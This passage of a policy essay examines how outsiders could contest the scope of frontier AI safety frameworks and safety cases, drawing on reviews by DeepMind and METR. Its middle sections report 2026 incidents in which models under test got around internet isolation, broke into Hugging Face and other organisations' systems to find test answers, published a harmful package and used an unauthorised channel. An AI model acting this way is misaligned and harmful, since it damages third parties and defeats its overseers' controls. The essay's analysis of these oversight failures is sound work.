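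The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third. The promises have mattered more since California passed a law in 2025 that lets large developers be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. If a framework promises nothing about discrimination, the company can't be fined under this rule for failing to address it.

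At least three of the frameworks have changed since the study began. xAI and DeepMind revised theirs while Stelling and colleagues were working, and the scores reflect the new versions. xAI dropped a commitment to let outside teams test its safeguards. DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder for objectors to know whom to write to. Anthropic published a new version in February 2026, too late for the study. The company removed a promise to pause development unilaterally but, unlike the other two, explained its reasons at length.

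### Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A safety case makes a more specific claim than a framework, so reviewers can examine its scope more exactly. In a safety case published in 2025, DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

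The reviewers could not establish which decision the safety case was meant to support. DeepMind cited it in the model's public documentation, but it may have been research rather than a basis for deploying the model. The reviewers also found gaps in nearly every part of its scope.

| Part of the scope | What DeepMind wrote | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Severity threshold | The model could not cause "severe harm" | How many deaths or how much damage this means, and why lesser harms don't count |
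| System | "AI model X" | Whether this is the model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards |
| Place of use | "Internal deployment" | Whether this means DeepMind or all of Google |
| Period | Immediate successors, within four months | Which measurable change would make the safety case invalid sooner |
| Kinds of risk | Harm from a misaligned model | Whether this includes a misaligned model that a person is also misusing |

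Where a model is used greatly affects who it could harm. Google has about 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Search, Android and Chrome. If those employees can use the model in their work, a failure could affect billions of people outside the company, although the term "internal deployment" does not bring them to mind.

DeepMind's framework also leaves out whole classes of risk. It covers misuse, AI that speeds up AI research, and misalignment. The reviewers point out that an earlier DeepMind paper described two more classes, harm from mistakes and harm that arises when many AI systems interact. The framework covers neither of these, nor combinations of the risks it does list. DeepMind evidently knew about these dangers, so it left them out by choice.

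DeepMind had also discussed severe harm in that earlier paper, where it deliberately set no exact threshold. It wrote that whether a particular harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" but is "the purview of society". This view of who should decide is close to Ulrich's conclusion that choosing a boundary is a question of legitimacy. But in the passage the reviewers quote, DeepMind names no body or procedure through which society could decide, and nobody can test a claim about severe harm until someone defines the term.

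In the same passage, DeepMind still settled part of the question by saying that a harm which happens regularly is not severe. Its example was a crash involving a self-driving car, since human drivers regularly have fatal crashes. Employers also unfairly reject good applicants every day, and officials wrongly refuse benefits. If an AI system did the same, DeepMind's rule would apparently exclude the harm, even if the system affected far more people than any one official could.

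The reviewers answered that until society reaches a consensus, DeepMind must state what scale of harm it means. To continue their work, they set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They based it on British government security guidance and consulted New York's RAISE Act, which, by their account, defines the death or severe injury of more than 50 people as catastrophic. An accident that killed 60 people and did little other damage would therefore count under the New York law but not in the review. The reviewers had no more authority than DeepMind to choose a threshold, but others can challenge their choice because they published it with their sources.

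DeepMind's clarification was about the breadth of its main claim. In the safety case's diagram, the claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, while the text mostly discusses severe harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had deliberately worded the claim broadly because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. This explanation doesn't settle the threshold, and DeepMind's September 2025 framework didn't set one for misalignment either. Stelling and colleagues quote the framework's statement that the capability levels for this risk are only illustrative and have no explicit criteria for accepting risk.

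In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, some of the same reviewers later proposed a partial remedy. They ask decision-makers to write down how they framed a decision and why. An outsider could then at least dispute the reasons.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had much more access to Anthropic than the DeepMind reviewers had to DeepMind. In 2025, Anthropic argued in a pilot report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report and internal documents, and interviewed staff.

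This access let METR influence Anthropic's report. An earlier version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier issues by revising its report or supplying more information.

But METR mostly examined the argument within the scope that Anthropic had set. Anthropic had listed nine pathways to sabotage, and METR agreed that a low risk on all nine would mean a low risk of sabotage overall. METR noted in a footnote that the report did not aim to cover other harms, such as politically biased content or help for novices who want to make biological weapons.

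METR did the same with a report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic listed eight pathways. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR had one objection to the section on where the conclusions apply. It said Anthropic should add the condition that no other major AI developer uses Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards. This is a useful point about scope because it concerns use of the model outside Anthropic, and spotting it took detailed knowledge of the argument.

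METR challenged the scope more directly in its review of another Anthropic report, on the danger that AI could automate research and development. Anthropic had examined only AI research, the field it knows best, and used it as an early warning for every other field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts that this approach is probably right but asks for an argument that dangerous automation would not arrive first in another field, such as biology. METR lacked the expertise to investigate the point deeply itself.

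Anthropic had also asked only whether the model could fully automate research. If AI systems ran every experiment and analysed every result while people chose the overall direction, research would not be fully automated by that test, but METR thought AI progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic's assessment left out that danger, much as the oil terminal study left out the tankers.

Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. METR objected to this statement, but removed the objection from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to make a correction. It kept both objections about scope. A company can correct a count much more easily than it can add a new field of research to its assessment.

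METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It eventually agreed because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no reports of the model automating a key field. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but didn't use it or remove any text. METR wants companies' rights in future reviews limited to redacting sensitive information.

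The review also didn't cover Anthropic's more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Under Anthropic's policy, when the company publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company broke this rule. Whether or not it did, an outsider could make that argument only because Anthropic had put the rule in writing.

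Outside review is still partly optional. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's board, may request an external review of a risk report. It had not requested one for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

METR has also begun to make its own assessments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has more control over the questions in its own assessments, although the companies had to agree to take part in this one.

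### Risks that companies added or dropped

If outside pressure widens what companies assess, their lists of risks should show it. Changes to these lists are easy to find, but it is harder to establish why companies made them.

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked the risk that its models could become dangerously persuasive. OpenAI admitted that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete and promised a "dedicated workstream" for adding new kinds. Stelling and colleagues found no such process in the later version. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list because it no longer fitted the company's criteria for severe harm, and said it would deal with persuasion through other policies. One of the new criteria is that a harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, which would be hard to show for a chatbot that slowly shifts the opinions of millions of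 people.

OpenAI presented this as its own decision, and there is no good evidence that outsiders asked for it. The change had less effect than it might have because OpenAI later signed the EU code, which requires it to assess harmful manipulation anyway.

By contrast, DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework two months after the EU code was finalized. It attributed the addition to its own research on how AI can manipulate people. The code, which Google had signed, probably had some influence, but DeepMind could have planned the change before then. Even if the code was decisive, affected people deserve little of the credit, because the civil society groups were mainly campaigning to include other risks.

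The strongest example of affected people's influence is OpenAI's decision, after a family's lawsuit, to test new models for emotional reliance. Once the problem had become impossible to ignore, more than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI define how its models should respond to people in distress. OpenAI made the new tests part of its routine checks but did not add emotional reliance to the severe risks in its framework, for which a high result could stop a release.

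Anthropic made a less noticeable change between its two sabotage reports. The 2025 list of pathways included a model harming the company through leaks, and the 2026 list did not. METR accepted both lists as sufficient. This suggests that a reviewer who starts from the company's list may not treat a missing item as a problem, though it doesn't show who wanted the pathway removed.

### Whether experts can stand in for affected people

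For some risks, experts may be the best representatives available. Nearly everyone could suffer if an AI model sabotaged safety research, and no group knows that danger from experience. Few people without technical training would think to ask whether a claim about "AI model X" includes the model's memory. In the study by Li and colleagues, members of the public often missed failures that begin before a chatbot gives an answer.

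Experts have no similar advantage in deciding which harms should count, and these reviewers mostly stayed close to the severe risks that companies already discuss. An engineer who reviewed the oil terminal study might notice that it never defines a large spill. But the engineer could easily be unaware that families along the channel live on the fish they catch there, and so accept a 100-tonne threshold that excludes the small leaks those families fear most.

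The group of reviewers is also small. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI co-wrote the framework study, helped to conceive the review of DeepMind's safety case, and co-wrote the survey of open problems by Ziosi and colleagues. The survey says that planning determines which impacts receive emphasis and which stakeholders take part, but it leaves out communication and consultation "to keep the scope manageable". That is reasonable in a long paper, but if several teams do the same, the question of how to consult affected people may go unstudied.

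A second team of experts with the same background would probably not correct this. Fischhoff and colleagues found that experienced mechanics, like students, failed to notice how much was missing from a diagram of car faults. Adding similar reviewers may uncover more errors in an argument without anyone questioning its scope.

Experts can represent affected people more convincingly when those people choose them and set their questions. The environmental groups at Berger's inquiry hired their own researchers, and the Innu brought their own expert to the Voisey's Bay review. A trade union or patients' charity could probably pay for about four person-months of work, which is what the DeepMind review took. It would still need the company to publish a safety case and be willing to explain what the case covers.

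## Designing a way to contest the scope of frontier AI assurance

Frontier AI developers use tests, safety frameworks and safety cases to assure others that their models are safe enough. People who think this assurance leaves out a harm have no regular way to get that harm added. No company or government is known to have built a full procedure for this, but other fields have tried most of the parts it would need: a published scope, funding for objectors, written replies, an independent ruling, rules for reopening the question and an appeal.

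Safety engineers have proposed what an AI developer's scope statement should contain. The rest of the design is inferred from the cases on pipelines, chemicals and public inquiries. A series of incidents in 2026 is useful for trying out the design on paper, because AI models under test entered the computer systems of organisations that had no part in assessing the tests.

### Tests that reached outside organisations

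In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some of their safeguards and tried to isolate them from the internet. The models got around the isolation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had also got into four accounts on other services. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company traced it to its own models four days later.

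Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July and found by the next day that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, in some cases as early as April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open. One model took data from a real company with the same name as the invented target. Another published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

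In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic both meant to keep their models off the internet, so they had evidently thought about the danger. But they seem not to have analyzed who would suffer if the isolation failed and how soon those people would find out. Anthropic wrote that a test containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk".

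The choice of activity mattered here much as it did for the oil tankers. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs, and six led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. An assessor who looked at a single run could have called the risk negligible, but at that rate the whole programme would produce about six break-ins. Four of the six break-ins were at the same company in the same exercise, so the rate is only a rough guide.

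### Publishing what the assurance leaves out

The procedure would start with a scope statement that anyone could read. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers find out the purpose of a safety case, the risks and system it covers, where people will use the system, and how long the case stays valid. It also calls for standard public disclosure of safety cases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes that decision-makers record what they do not understand and whether it matters.

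Neither proposal gives affected people a right to respond. Even with that right, they could respond only if the developer justified each exclusion in a way outsiders could check.

| Reason for leaving out a harm | What the developer would publish | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|
| It is too small to matter | A rough estimate, and the level that would change the decision | Tankers in the oil terminal study |
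| Another law or assessment covers it | Which one, and who enforces it | Discrimination in the EU code |
| Nobody can measure it yet | What the developer tried, and a description of the harm in words | Cohere's reason for leaving out nuclear risks |
| It cannot happen | Who checked, how and when | Models with "no internet access" |

The duty to publish a scope helped the asbestos groups because they could point to a written exclusion. A scope statement from Anthropic might have said that its tests could not harm outsiders because the models had no internet access. To say who had confirmed this, Anthropic's staff or its testing partner would first have had to check the connection. Anthropic later listed such checks among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

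A statement organised by cause could still have missed part of the problem, by covering only misaligned models or only human mistakes. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to a failure of the testing setup than of the models' alignment. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had misread evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task. Starting from the harm, such as damage to an outside company's systems, avoids having to guess the cause in advance.

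### Paying identified groups to comment

The body that later rules on the scope, not the developer, would use the statement to list the kinds of people who could be harmed. It would invite groups that represent them and let others apply. Nobody could have predicted which security company a test would hit, but the kinds of organisation exposed were predictable, and included platforms that host software, cloud providers, and small businesses with weak security. Hugging Face would have been an obvious organisation to invite, since AI developers use it to share models and data.

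These groups would need money, as the objectors at Berger's inquiry did. The DeepMind review took about four person-months, so five groups doing the same amount of work would need about 20. A levy on developers could fund the grants, and the ruling body could distribute them so that no company chose its own critics.

The groups could borrow a method from the same review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers work out their own routes to harm and compare them with the developer's. When the reviewers did this with DeepMind's claim that a model would need great skill at deception to cause severe harm, they found counterexamples in ordinary accidents, including a faulty 2024 software update that crashed 8.5 million computers. A hosting platform could start with the losses it fears most and work backwards to what an AI model would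 have to do to cause them.

Berger's inquiry and Canada's assessment law are good precedents for the funding, but no developer or regulator is known to have paid affected groups to comment on a frontier safety case. Before July 2026, few people outside the field knew how developers ran tests, so a hosting platform might not have asked about them.

### Replies and rulings

The developer would answer every distinct request in a public log, giving the date, the group's name, the answer and the reason. If it accepted a request, it would also give the page where the analysis appears, so that it could not satisfy the request by merely mentioning the topic. It could answer identical form letters together.

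Someone other than the developer has to rule on the requests it rejects, because a duty to reply is not enough on its own. US agencies often gave comments only a minimal acknowledgement. The EU code has no such arrangement. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities, all of which the developer assigns internally: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance.

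The ruling body could ask four questions, which come mostly from the court cases:

- Is there a plausible route from the developer's activity to the harm?
- Can the developer influence it, as Trans Mountain could influence the tankers?
- Can someone assess it meaningfully, in numbers or in words?
- Could the answer change what the developer does?

If all four answers were yes, the developer would have to analyse the harm. The body would let the developer choose the method and reach its own conclusion, as the Ninth Circuit let the regulator do in the Diablo Canyon case. The regulator's staff then produced an analysis that outsiders could not check, so an independent expert should also review the developer's analysis.

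A request to study what an escaped model could do to other companies would probably pass. The developer runs the tests and can examine earlier runs for signs of trouble, and the study could lead it to monitor tests as they happen. But the body ruling on the request might have accepted OpenAI's isolation as adequate, because the models escaped through a flaw unknown to the software's maker. In that case, the request's main benefit would have been a plan for warning the victims.

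Berger's rulings and the old Dutch commission's advice show that an independent body can widen the scope of an assessment. But neither Berger nor the commission had to judge a technology that changes within months, and nobody has tested binding rulings on the scope of frontier AI assurance.

### Reopening the scope and appealing

A scope that was reasonable in January may be too narrow by June. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a safety case state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. The procedure would extend this idea to the scope, which the developer would have to reconsider when:

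- a model under test affects anyone outside it;
- another developer reports a similar incident;
- the developer gives its models new tools or uses them somewhere new;
- an affected group presents evidence that did not exist before;
- the statement reaches its expiry date.

The best evidence for such triggers is Anthropic's own review. Anthropic began it because of OpenAI's disclosure and within a day found three incidents, the oldest of which had gone unnoticed for about three months. The review was voluntary, and a company with more to hide might not have done one.

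OpenAI had an earlier warning in late May, when one of its teams saw AI agents communicating through an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the May incident was, and tests resumed after repairs. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems within days. A written trigger would have required the May team to report what it saw to whoever was responsible for the scope, though the team might still not have recognised that the trigger had been met.

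Developers would also have to tell the organisations affected and invite them to comment on the revised assessment. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on the investigation. Anthropic says it has told everyone affected and added tests for the behaviour it found, which its earlier testing "did not anticipate". The new tests widened its assessment, but there is no public sign that the organisations its models entered asked for or helped choose them.

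Either side could appeal against a ruling if the body ignored evidence, applied the wrong test or gave no reasons. Courts are a strong precedent for appeals, but they can be slow, as Sarah Finch's case showed, so an AI appeal would need a deadline of perhaps 60 days. The developer could continue its work during the appeal, unless the omitted harm might be severe and hard to reverse.

### What the law already allows

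Existing laws contain pieces of this procedure, but mostly for people other than those whom the tests harmed.

| Legal opening | Who may use it | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about a model developer's duties, EU | Firms that build AI systems on its model | None public; complaints are confidential |
| General AI Act complaint tool, EU | Anyone, but not about model developers' duties | Cannot reach this dispute |
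| Alert by the scientific panel, EU | A majority of the panel | None reported |
| Incident report, California | Developers and members of the public | No public figures yet |
| Enforcement, California | The attorney general | None known over an omitted harm |
| Enforcement, New York | The attorney general | Law not yet in force |

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) sets out how a "downstream provider", a firm that builds an AI system on someone else's model, can complain that the model's developer failed to assess systemic risks. The firm must give its name and show that it qualifies as a downstream provider. Being hacked by a model does not make a company a downstream provider, so Hugging Face could use this channel against OpenAI only if it also offered a system built on an OpenAI model. A firm that offered such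 a system could complain even if it had not been harmed.

The European Commission also runs a complaint tool open to everyone, but the tool excludes the articles of the Act that contain model developers' duties. There is also an anonymous whistleblower channel for people with a professional connection to a company.

The scientific panel, made up of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026, has more influence. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that a simple majority can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes. One third of the members can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, although the AI Office may refuse. An affected group can send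 the panel evidence but cannot make it act.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, during the year before full enforcement powers began. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until June 2026, so the panel existed for only about two months of that year.

The AI Act's scientific panel has since contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every case in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed in their risk assessments. This is the closest any outside body with legal powers has come to questioning the scope of these assessments. The questions came after the harm, and there is no sign that the affected organisations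 helped to write them.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. The Commission said publicly only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

An investigation would have to deal with the Act's research exemption, which generally covers research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the exemption covers the tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) notes that research outside the exceptions must comply with the whole Act.

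The exemption may be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI distinguished it from a "pre-release" model that took part in the same incident, which suggests that Sol was already on the market. Canada's guide to its directive on automated decisions has a more practical rule, which exempts test systems until they affect real people. Under that rule, the 2026 tests would have come within scope as soon as the models entered someone else's system.

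California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The public can report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is due to publish its first annual summary of incidents in 2027. Most kinds of incident in the definition involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come true, so a security breach that hurts nobody may not qualify. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and the law gives outsiders no way to demand that a developer add a harm to its framework.

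New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It too leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Faster reports could help trigger a review of the scope, if the state passes them on to the organisations affected.

### Short release cycles and secret information

New models arrive every few months, but the panel for the Voisey's Bay mine took 140 days to settle its guidelines. A consultation that long would outlast DeepMind's safety case, which DeepMind expected to cover successor models for four months. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* warns that pressure to work faster is already reducing scrutiny.

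Developers' activities change more slowly than their models. Anthropic began its cybersecurity tests in February 2025, and the earliest known incident took place 11 months later. That was enough time to consult outsiders about the testing programme, even though the models changed. People could comment on the full scope once a year and on changes within, say, 30 days. This schedule would not work for a model with a dangerous new ability that nobody expected. The ruling body would have to decide whether to delay the release or allow it under temporary conditions before affected people had a proper chance to respond.

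Some information is too dangerous or private to publish. A company can usually say that it tests whether its models help people make biological weapons without revealing the test questions, but disclosing that it has not tested for a particular weakness could help an attacker. Secrecy can also protect the people affected. Anthropic, for example, withheld most of its records of the incidents to protect the organisations whose systems its models had entered.

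The developer could put sensitive parts in a closed annex and publish a description of what it withheld and why. California's law already requires something similar when developers redact their published documents. The affected groups could choose representatives to read the annex under a duty of confidence. Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a company can accept such access, because it lets METR read records from beyond the period of the incidents and allows staff to share confidential information with it. Mothers for Peace asked for similar access at Diablo Canyon and lost, so the rules would have to include the right from the start. Even then, most people would have to rely on what a representative told them.

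### People who cannot take part

A frontier model may affect people in every country, including some not yet born, so no set of five groups can represent them all. The procedure can still be useful if it aims to find omitted harms rather than measure public opinion, because one well-informed group may be enough to point out a harm that millions would suffer. The Collective Intelligence Project's discussions in more than 70 countries show that organisers can at least seek out concerns from outside Europe and the United States.

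Future people need someone to speak for them. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations who advises public bodies but cannot overrule them. An advocate in an AI case could ask about harms that last for decades, but nobody could correct the advocate on behalf of people who don't exist yet. Two sincere advocates might also disagree about whether future people would want AI development to go faster or slower. The ruling body could reasonably accept advocates' questions about long-term harm while giving little weight to their claims about what future people want.

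Well-organised groups may dominate the available seats. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission, elected two co-chairs in November, one from a digital rights group and one from an AI company. This balance makes it harder for companies to control the agenda but does little for people who belong to no organisation. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not even know they had a reason to complain.

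Grants can help affected people if the body that rules on requests uses some of the money to find unrepresented groups. It should also judge requests by their reasons instead of counting supporters. Companies might still misuse the procedure, for example by submitting hundreds of requests to slow down a competitor. The body could refuse requests from rivals that would not bear the harm, although some large firms both compete with a developer and depend on its models.

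### Competition with catastrophic risks

A safety researcher might object that the procedure would take attention away from the worst dangers. Few people understand these models well, and a team that spends a month replying to comments about biased job software has one month less to test whether a model could sabotage its developer. Bagley's account of US environmental law suggests this could get worse if staff write long replies mainly to protect themselves in an appeal.

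Two rules would limit the work. Groups could add harms but not remove those the law already requires developers to assess, and developers would make a rough estimate of each added harm before anyone ordered a full study. If a developer received 40 distinct requests and spent two working days on each, the rough estimates would take about four person-months.

The two kinds of risk also overlap more than the objection assumes. A hosting platform's concern about break-ins would have covered the event that OpenAI later called a "warning shot" about highly capable AI agents. Harms such as prejudice against a dialect overlap less, so the choice there depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is and on whether the developer could hire other people to do the extra work. A company that can pay for both has a weak excuse for leaving out the smaller harm, but a small developer may have a good one.

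### A small trial

One developer could try the untested parts of this design on its cybersecurity tests without waiting for a new law. It would publish a scope statement, give an outside body a copy of its staff's existing work plan, and pay five groups to comment within 30 days. The outside body would rule on any requests the developer rejected.

The work plan matters because it would show what the staff already intended to study. If the final assessment analysed a harm that was in neither the statement nor the plan, and the log showed that one group had requested it, that would be better evidence of influence than most studies of environmental comments have produced. If the groups raised only what the staff had already planned to study, the developer would have paid for up to 20 person-months of work without widening the assessment's scope.
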